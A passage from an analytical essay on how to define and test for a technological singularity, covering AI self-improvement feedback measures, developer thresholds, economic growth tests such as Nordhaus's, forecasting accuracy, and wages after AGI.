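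Capability can remain finite even if the exponent is always above 1. Kendiukhov describes a case in which the machine's contribution to research rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. The exponent then stays above 1 but approaches it, and capability grows faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any date. If the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed margin, capability always becomes infinite within a finite time. If it falls towards 1, the outcome depends on how slowly it falls.

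Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, so nobody will observe a literal strong singularity. Observers could at most find an exponent above 1 over some range of capability. That would establish self-sustaining acceleration within that range, but not how far it continues.

### A test for an exponent above 1

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a way to look for such an exponent in real data. Taking logarithms turns the growth equation into a straight line whose slope is *p*:

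log(d*I*/d*t*) = log *c* + *p* log *I*

Their test therefore has four steps.

1. Measure capability repeatedly and calculate its growth rate between measurements.
2. Plot the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability.
3. Fit a line to the points within a moving window of time, and use its slope as the estimate of *p*.
4. Start from the hypothesis that *p* is 1 or less, and reject it only if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than the margin of error.

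This test has a measurement and a passing value. One advantage over level definitions is that it doesn't need a human comparator, so nobody has to decide whether the machine should beat a typical person or the best expert.

The test needs a lot of data. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of measurements required, which rises with the noise in the growth rates and falls as capability covers a wider range. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2, as in the bottom row of the table, and observers typically misjudge the growth rate by about 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the feedback within the first two years, they would need about 130 independent measurements, or more than one a week. With a dozen, the test would miss the feedback about four times in five.

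This makes a negative result hard to interpret. The researchers say that a sustained failure to reject the hypothesis, combined with a check on limits such as electrical power and bandwidth, "certifies nonsingularity". But a failure to reject may only mean there are too few measurements. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the check on physical limits, which assumes that the relation between resources and progress will also hold at capabilities nobody has yet reached.

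A positive result could be misleading too, because the slope doesn't separate feedback from growing investment. Suppose capability does nothing to help research, so the true exponent is 0, but a company doubles its research effort every year. If capability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.35 a year, the test gives an exponent of 1.25 at year 2. Jafari and colleagues also outline a longer calculation that estimates the contributions of computing, data and energy separately. Testing AI would require something like it, because developers have rapidly increased all their inputs.

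### The exponent depends on the scale

Walsh pointed out the more basic difficulty that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same change of scale can reverse the result of the test. On the path with an exponent of 1.2, the test gives 1.2 at year 2, which indicates runaway feedback. An observer who recorded log *I* instead of *I* would rank the same machines in the same order, but would get an estimate of (*p* − 1) log *I*, or 0.2 × 1.12 = 0.22, and would report strongly diminishing returns.

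Jafari and colleagues claim that changes of this sort don't affect the estimate, but even adding a constant changes it. Adding 1 to every score on the purely exponential path raises the estimate at year 2 from 1 to 1.37. They are right that adding a constant can't stop a path from reaching infinity, but the test measures the slope over a limited period, and that slope does change.

They also propose a standard scale, based on the logarithm of a model's errors relative to the lowest error rate possible. Its zero is the model's performance on a reference date, so the estimated exponent depends on which date they choose. The scale also has a maximum, so capability could never become infinite on it, although its growth rate could. For example, if a model starts with twice the lowest possible error on every task, its capability can't rise above 0.69.

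A change of scale can create a singularity as well as hide one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines chess programs whose intelligence rises steadily from 0 towards 1, the score for perfect play. Replacing each score *I* with 1 ÷ (1 − *I*) makes the scores go to infinity as the programs approach perfect play. But the last improvement before perfect play is tiny, so Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible. There is less agreement about the natural scale for intelligence in general.

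Two common measures of AI progress illustrate the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The best models' ECI scores have risen roughly linearly, which corresponds to an exponent of 0. Their time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, have grown roughly exponentially, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Both measures cover many of the same models, so the difference in exponents comes largely from the scale used.

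Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected help explain the straight line. Developers have increased the computing used for training four- or fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective every year. Each doubling of effective computing adds about 4.5 points to the index, so these rates together imply a steady rise of about 17 points a year. The straight line thus depended on exponentially growing inputs, and it can't show what would happen if they stopped growing.

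### Who could observe a speed explosion

Some arguments for a singularity concern speed instead of intelligence. Hutter quotes a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, faster computers make the researchers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

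Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world and asks who would notice if it sped up. If faster hardware sped up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs would notice no change in themselves. They could detect the speedup only by looking at the outside world, which would seem to slow down and eventually stop.

People outside would see the programs speed up. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would not keep up. The programs would also have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either side.

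His conclusion depends heavily on the programs' isolation. If they sent out proofs, medicines and computer designs, people could test these without following the reasoning behind them. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. People could also count the useful results that arrived each month, until there were too many to check. They might never establish that growth was infinite, but they could tell that it was accelerating.

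### Feedback measured by costs

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with scales by measuring something with natural units, such as the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. Whether that cost has halved does not depend on which benchmark people prefer.

Burtsev (2026) takes this approach in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defining a reproduction number for AI research comparable to the one for an epidemic. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement generates, multiplied by the share that survives the development process and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, while below 1 its effects die away.

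Suppose cutting the cost of research tasks by 1 per cent could raise later research productivity by 0.6 per cent, but slow reviews and failed experiments halve this gain to 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that the remaining improvements become 0.24 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.3 ÷ 0.24 = 1.25. If improvements fed back immediately, the exponent in the growth equation would be 1.06.

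In practice, an improvement takes effect only with the next generation of models. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a new generation every six months, a small initial advantage could grow by at most about 56 per cent a year. Hiring more researchers would speed up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it wouldn't change the reproduction number. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, and that no particular level of capability marks its onset. The self-improvement threshold therefore differs from every definition based on a level of capability.

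Companies may also cross the threshold jointly. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through published papers, shared software and departing staff. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together their number is 1.1, which measurements taken inside only one laboratory would not show.

Burtsev doesn't estimate the number for real AI research. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a similar estimate by multiplying three quantities:

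- the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- the effect of better AI on research effort
- the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability

If the product exceeds 1, progress will accelerate even with a fixed number of people and computers. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5 if capability is measured by raising *e* to the power of the ECI. The second must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which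 is below the threshold.

This calculation handles the problem of scales well. If Epoch AI halved the size of each point on the index, each point would raise research productivity by half as much, but the same improvement in algorithms would yield twice as many points, so the product would stay the same.

The inputs are less reliable. Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms have improved, partly because some consider only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while others consider the whole process. The table below repeats the calculation with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and keeps their other figures.

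| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Product if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times (pretraining, their choice) | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, AI research would already have passed the threshold. That row probably exaggerates the feedback, because it assumes that research inputs still only triple each year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are growing faster, each unit accounts for less of the progress. Still, the conclusion depends on a number that published studies put anywhere between 1.5 and 10.

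The 9 per cent is also uncertain because it relies on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model was about 4. If the index rose by 15 points while engineers became four times as productive, the gain per point would be between 9 and 10 per cent, but it would be only about 2 per cent if they became 1.4 times as productive. Faster engineers may also have to wait for experiments to finish, so total research effort could rise by less than their productivity.

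Older evidence suggests that strong feedback is unusual. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors found exponents well below 1, so steady progress required ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also found that progress wouldn't have sustained an acceleration without additional feedback. AI's contribution to research could supply that feedback, and the productivity reports suggest that this contribution is growing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

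Such an acceleration could also be brief. If a program uses its chips at 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed. An acceleration based on improvements like this would end once they ran out. It could also remain narrow, because AI that is excellent at optimising algorithms might improve much more slowly at other work.

### What AI agents contribute to research

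Direct evidence about the loop would show how much AI systems improve AI on their own. So far, results depend heavily on the task. Developers' reports, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, indicate that models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. These results weaken Walsh's 2016 claim that only people improve learning algorithms, but benchmark problems are much tidier than training a new model.

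METR tested agents on a more realistic problem, the NanoGPT training competition. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the program that had set record 78 in March 2026. At the estimated cost of human work, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. The agents have made only small contributions so far.

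METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the contributors spent much of their time on ideas that failed. But the starting point was well chosen. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. An agent given a badly written program could make it much faster with changes any expert would have made. A program that experts have already improved dozens of times is a better test of whether an agent can add anything new.

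Data on usage show much faster change. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher there spent close to zero a day on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

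Researchers probably wouldn't spend so much on useless agents. But spending measures an input, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an agent may write 500 lines where a person would write 50. A better study would randomly give some research teams a stronger model and others a weaker one, with the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved the next system. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial of this kind, and also want developers to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents.

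### Developers' thresholds

Developers have set their own thresholds, mostly based on the pace of research and how much of it AI can do. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set a higher bar for its most serious category. A model would qualify if it enabled a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months, or if it were a superhuman research agent.

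These thresholds are easier to check than a feedback exponent, because a developer can compare the time between equally large improvements before and after it adopts a new model. The developer still has to decide which improvements are equally large, so the problem of scales remains, and it has to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and computing. Doubling *c* in the growth equation doubles the pace of progress without changing the exponent, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold once and never accelerate again.

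On the path with an exponent of 1.2, the percentage growth rate has doubled after five years and is five times its initial value after eight. A twofold threshold would therefore give five years' warning before the equation reached infinity, and a fivefold threshold would give two years' warning.

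## Definitions by economic growth and by unpredictability

Economists can look for a singularity without deciding how to measure intelligence. Statistics offices already publish estimates of each country's output, and measuring the total in yen instead of dollars doesn't change its growth rate. Growth definitions therefore avoid the problem of choosing a scale, which complicates estimates of machine self-improvement. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how well people foresee events, so anyone using an unpredictability definition must first design a test.

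### Hanson's growth modes

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson (1998) notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that such forecasts soon became a standard warning against trusting a fitted curve too far. He fitted the same kind of curve to world output since two million BC, and it reached infinity in 2004.

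Hanson used a different model, in which output grows exponentially for long periods, which he calls growth modes, and very occasionally switches to a faster mode. This model fitted much better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent instead of 10.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

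The last row looks odd because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a long transition that reaches its midpoint in 2020, when growth is halfway between the rates of the old and new modes, or about 5.5 per cent a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts actual growth since 1900 at an average of about 3 per cent a year, so the model's estimate for the present seems too high.

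In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson calls each switch of mode a singularity. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and industrial economies about 60 times as fast as farming ones. If the next switch were similar, he writes, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time in the table by 250 and by 60 gives roughly that range, but dividing the 15-year doubling time he gives in the article gives three weeks to three months.

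He argues that an improvement in one small sector, such as manufacturing, could not cause such a jump. The cause would have to replace human labour, which directly earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most of the important mental work as well as people would be enough, because factories can copy a machine much faster than parents and schools can produce a trained worker. A growth singularity could therefore begin before any machine surpassed the best experts.

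The evidence for a further switch is weak. Hanson has only two well-documented switches to extrapolate from, and his figures for early output come largely from population estimates. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 as estimates for the arrival of the next mode, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The switch may be overdue or the pattern may be a coincidence, and two cases are too few to tell.

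### How fast is explosive growth?

Later researchers chose thresholds far below a doubling every month. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy in about 2.6 years. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a range of 20 to 30 per cent to define "transformative AI". The economist William Nordhaus sets the threshold for the singularity at 20 per cent, or a doubling every 3.8 years.

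These definitions answer most of the five questions well. The measurement is output, the comparison is with the economy's own past, and the judges are statisticians who publish on a fixed schedule. A complete definition would also specify how long the growth must last, since an economy recovering from a war or pandemic can grow unusually fast for a year. Growth of roughly 9 per cent a year, as in Jack Clark's scenario for the United States, would be extraordinary but wouldn't reach any of the three thresholds.

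### Nordhaus's seven tests

A threshold of 20 per cent doesn't show whether the economy is approaching it, so Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that should appear earlier. He pointed out that computers can improve at any speed without affecting growth much, because information can't replace food, and making most goods still takes labour, energy and materials.

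Whether growth speeds up depends on how readily buyers and producers switch to information when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information falls by 10 per cent relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 1.25, people use about 12.5 per cent more of it relative to other things, so its share of spending rises by about 2.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 5 per cent more, and its share falls by about 5 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving part and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, slow-improving work such as nursing takes up a growing share of the economy, until better computers add little to growth.

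In production, an elasticity above 1 has a stronger effect, because computers and software help make more computers and software. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth passes the top of his chart after about 70 years. Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. A growth singularity therefore doesn't require machines that improve machines at an increasing rate.

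Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and added one for consumer spending. He applied all seven to US data.

| Series | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shift towards goods with fast-falling prices | A slight shift away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Rise | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
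| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Fall ever faster | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output | Rise rapidly | A slow fall | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | A rise in intellectual property from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
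| Wage growth | Rise | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Even the positive results were weak. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when about 80 per cent of income goes to capital, and the United States would reach that share around 2100 if it kept rising at its recent pace. Computers and other information equipment had shrunk as a share of the capital stock since 1990, although software's share had grown. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

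He reached the date of 2100 by extending the recent trend in a straight line. But under the theory he was testing, the trend should steepen as a singularity approaches. So 2100 is an estimate of how far away the threshold was at the pace of the 2000s. If the theory is right, it is a poor forecast of when the economy would reach that threshold.

Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics miss the value of digital goods. He estimated that poor measurement of consumer technology could hide at most 0.025 percentage points of productivity growth a year, and that ignoring free internet services hides another 0.04. Both figures seem to be miscalculated. Consumer technology was about 2.5 per cent of the economy, so underestimating its productivity growth by 10 points a year would make the figure for the whole economy 0.25 points too low. His assumptions about internet use imply about 0.1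 points. Even with these larger figures, the statistics could be missing a modest improvement in productivity, but nothing close to growth of 20 per cent.

### Newer data to 2026

The strongest recent sign of acceleration is in productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes companies are beginning to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

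CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output grew at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. New technology could produce that pattern, but so could firms shedding surplus staff they had kept through a downturn. If companies were replacing workers with machines, investment should also have risen, but growth in capital input fell.

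AI may not have been in wide enough use to explain the jump. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI's share of work hours rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. At that pace, it would have gained about 3.2 points over the year. To account for the whole 1.3-point improvement, workers would have needed to get about 40 per cent more done in the hours newly spent using AI. The gain needed could be lower, because better tools may also have helped people who already used AI.

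Over a longer period, there is little sign of acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon find that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. If that pattern continues, percentage growth will keep falling.

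The capital-share test has not become more favourable either. Haver Analytics, a data company, tracked labour's share of income in US private business up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that the large fall many people expect from AI had not yet happened.

These results don't rule out a growth singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which output becomes infinite in finite time even if the economy as a whole needs both workers and machines. Production generates data, which makes machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines, which generate more data. Neither data nor machines could cause runaway growth alone. Within each task, a machine can replace a person completely, and as machines improve, this eventually outweighs the need for people in other tasks. A low elasticity measured today may therefore be a poor guide to later decades.

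The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows six indicators from the 2021 journal version of Nordhaus's paper. One is whether capital can readily replace labour, which his earlier simulation assumed. The lab set rules for judging how strong the evidence from each series is, so its researchers can't easily reinterpret a figure after seeing it. It warns that the indicators are consistent with explosive growth but don't prove that it is coming.

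### A public signal that comes late

Growth definitions are easier to test than most level definitions because they rely on national accounts. An AI company can't select these figures the way it selects which benchmarks to publish, and it can't easily improve them by training a model on the test.

The main weakness of definitions based on economic growth is that they take years to test. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) finds that in 75 years of US data, new technology made capital cheaper but never produced a lasting rise in what each dollar of new capital could do. If that capability improved by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate would nearly double, but the increase would take about 13 years, the lifetime of existing equipment. If AI has begun to make new capital more capable, economists might not be sure until the late 2030s. They also have to wait for official data to be revised.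 In February 2026, US statisticians cut their estimate of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

A growth definition can also miss a capability that machines already have. Nordhaus's tests would be mostly negative in the imagined world of 2040, even though a machine there outperforms every specialist. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, asks whether his tests are a good guide to when advanced AI will arrive. The years since 2015 suggest they aren't. Machines have gone from failing at school mathematics to proving results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations, yet the clearest change in his series is one good year for productivity.

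An economist could reply that an ability which leaves living standards unchanged hardly deserves to be called a singularity. That is a sensible reason to prefer a growth definition for questions about income. It is less persuasive for questions about who controls weapons or governments, because machines could greatly change who has that control without adding much to output.

### Who can't foresee what

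The claim that foresight will fail is less clear than the claim that growth will accelerate. Stanislaw Ulam's account of his conversation with John von Neumann describes a break in human affairs but doesn't mention prediction. Life after such a break can still be predictable, just as a family that has sold its farm can know that its old life is over and still foresee its new one quite well.

In 1993, Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they couldn't imagine. But he called superhuman intelligence, not unpredictability, the essence of the singularity.

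Vinge (1998) later made the weaker claim, in *Singularity*, that superhuman minds would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also said he enjoyed speculating about the world afterwards, and he ranked several possible routes to the singularity by likelihood. Progress can be hard to understand and still be predictable in some respects. For example, a spectator can be sure that a chess engine will beat a grandmaster without being able to predict or explain its moves.

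Hanson makes detailed forecasts about life after his growth singularity, including very high interest rates, more local production and robot workers a few millimetres tall in crowded cities. Even if these forecasts are wrong, they show that someone can accept a growth definition and reject an unpredictability definition.

A definition based on unpredictability should specify who can't predict events. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hinted at it to the company's chief executive days before the public heard, so the two of them could predict news that surprised nearly everyone else. If AI systems become excellent forecasters, anyone who consults one might also be able to predict events, even if nobody understands its reasoning.

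The definition also needs to specify what becomes unpredictable and how far ahead. Astronomers will still be able to predict eclipses however clever machines become, and nobody has ever been able to predict politics a century ahead. Since there has always been a limit to how far ahead people can predict, the definition has to require that this limit move closer.

### A test by forecast accuracy

Researchers could look for such a change by collecting forecasts every year and scoring them. They would need questions from many subjects, chosen by a fixed method, with answers due one, two, five and ten years later. A common measure is the Brier score:

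Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some questions are easier than others, so researchers should compare the result with a simple rule, such as assuming that events will happen as often as they did in the past:

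skill = 1 − (forecasters' score ÷ simple rule's score)

If forecasters looking five years ahead score 0.15 and the rule scores 0.20, their skill is 0.25. If skill falls to zero first for five-year questions, then for two-year questions and finally for one-year questions, the wall is moving closer. If five-year skill stays at 0.25, people foresee events as well as before relative to the rule, however strange those events seem. The rule may do worse as the world changes, so researchers should publish both scores as well as the ratio.

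This test has a delay too, since nobody can score a five-year forecast for five years. Wars and pandemics could also reduce forecasting skill, so a drop wouldn't by itself show that machines were the cause.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of progress that came sooner than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. Alpöge thought he had decades to work on it. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might be able to solve it by 2050, which is consistent with a proof in 2026.

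Even the date of 2035 may not have been a bad forecast. Someone who gave even odds of a proof by the end of 2035, and the same chance each year until one appeared, would have put the chance of a proof in 2026 at about 7 per cent. Events that unlikely happen fairly often, so we can't tell from one early proof whether the forecaster was poor or unlucky.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of AI test scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50 per cent. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of recognising deliberately distorted images.

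Other forecasts put AI too early. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their date for weakly general AI later, but their original date isn't a miss until it passes or the event happens. Vinge's forecast is also partly unsettled, since he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

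### Which errors would count

A missed forecast shows that the forecaster lacked information or used it badly, not that nobody could have done better. In 2015 Nordhaus expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2017, but none did so until 2022. The trend he used was reasonable, but his starting figure was ten times too high. With the correct figure, he would have predicted 2021 from the same trend.

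Errors that all point the same way are also weak evidence of unpredictability. If forecasters regularly expect results five years too late, they can subtract five years next time. Stronger evidence would be errors that persist after forecasters have seen their past results and tried to correct their mistakes. These errors should also appear among well-informed people with access to the best AI, in many unrelated subjects, and when forecasting only as far ahead as earlier forecasters had done well.

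The known misses don't form that pattern. They come mostly from forecasts about AI and mathematics, and journalists are more likely to report a surprise than a correct prediction. Forecasts about AI, such as Good's, were also poor long before 2026, so another bad one isn't evidence that foresight has got worse. Some developments have been fairly regular. Someone who extended the straight-line trend in the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index could have estimated the next score well without knowing which famous problem would be solved.

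## The argument that surpassed humans become dispensable

If machines far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity, many people would conclude that the world no longer needed them. I. J. Good drew a narrower conclusion about his ultraintelligent machine. As Klainerman notes, Good thought it would be the last invention people had to make, provided they could keep it under control. The broader conclusion rests on three premises:

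1. Machines solve every problem better than people do.
2. The world needs people only for solving problems.
3. Anyone who needs a problem solved will use the better solver.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that people are dispensable, meaning not needed. But "dispensable" has at least four senses, and the conclusion requires a further assumption in each.

| Sense of "dispensable" | What it means | What the argument must also assume |
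|---|---|---|
| For the quality of results | The work would turn out just as well without people | A person can't improve on what the machine does alone |
| For earning a living | Nobody would pay people enough for their work to live on | Human work is worth very little wherever machines do it better |
| For holding control | Companies and governments could ignore what people want | People have a say only because others need their help |
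| In moral worth | What happens to people would no longer matter for its own sake | People matter only because they are useful |

Even if only the quality of results matters, a person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its results. Suppose a machine and a doctor each estimate the right dose of a drug. The machine is typically wrong by 1 milligram and the doctor by 2, and their errors are unrelated. An average that gives the machine's estimate four times as much weight is typically wrong by only 0.89 milligrams, which is better than the machine alone. The benefit shrinks as the gap in accuracy widens. If the doctor were typically wrong by 10 milligrams, the best average would improve on the machine by half a per cent, which might not be worth the doctor's time. Experiments with such teams are needed to measure how much people add to a machine's work.

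### Comparative advantage

People sometimes use a worse solver because the better one may have something more valuable to do. Economists call this **comparative advantage**. A party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing the work where its disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 letters or design ten machine parts in an hour. A person can write ten letters in an hour or design one part in ten hours. The AI is ten times as fast at letters and 100 times as fast at design. If the person spends an hour writing ten of the letters, the AI has six more minutes for design, which is enough for one more part. If the person spent that hour on design instead, they would complete a tenth of a part. The two therefore get more done if the person writes letters, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

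Trade leaves the person with work, but not with a living wage. The AI writes letters for 2 cents each, so nobody will pay a person more than that for letters of the same quality. At ten letters an hour, the person can earn at most $0.20, or $1.60 for an eight-hour day. The same calculation works for any task:

highest possible wage = price of an AI hour × (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour)

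The person could earn $15 an hour from letters only if the price of an AI hour rose to $150. While it stays at $2, nobody who is slower than the AI at every task can earn more than $2 an hour.

People may not even get the work. The AI can write ten letters in six minutes, so if explaining the job to a person and checking the results takes it seven, delegating loses time even when the person works for free.

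Some people hope that a superintelligent machine would keep trading with us anyway. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin describe a common comparison in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. The machine's time would always have other uses, so it might gain by leaving some jobs to people. The example of the letters supports this up to a point, but it also shows how little people might earn.

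### Wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where such wages might settle. He assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, which probably includes producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more "supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

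Comparative advantage might seem to reserve some of the bottleneck work for people. For example, machines could produce all the energy while people grew all the food. But the number of farmers would stay roughly constant, so food production would soon hold back an economy with ever more energy. Owners of computing would do better to use some of it for farming. Machines and people would then work side by side, and a farmer would be worth only the computing that he or she saved:

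wage = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the computing needed to do whichever of the person's tasks requires the most, and *A* is the value of what one unit of computing produces. If writing letters is the letter-writer's best option, *C* is a tenth of an AI hour and *A* is $2, so the formula again gives $0.20. People who do supplementary work that machines have left to them earn less than the formula gives, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work as well.

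As computing grows, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing would therefore have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion people. The fall towards zero is a long-run result with no date, and it depends on whether a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work.

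Yet total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI, because workers in a competitive economy could always form a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This limits how bad the example of the letters could become, since if everyone's pay bought less than it does today, people could return to growing food, building houses and teaching for one another.

This reassurance covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose. If ten people earn $30 an hour each and AGI raises one person's wage to $250 but cuts the others' to $10, the total rises from $300 to $340 while nine of the ten lose two-thirds of their pay. The zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He answers that income from land would rise and that "we own these other factors", but a tenant who owns no land would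 gain nothing from higher rents.

The speed of automation also matters. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a group of workers' wages can drop suddenly when a machine learns the last task that only they could do.

Restrepo's title refers to a different loss, that of being needed by the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy "we would not be missed". People there still have jobs and wages, but their work adds almost nothing to living standards. This can happen without a growth singularity. Even when AI also does the science, growth in the model stays at a steady rate unless the supply of computing explodes.

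### Leontief's horses

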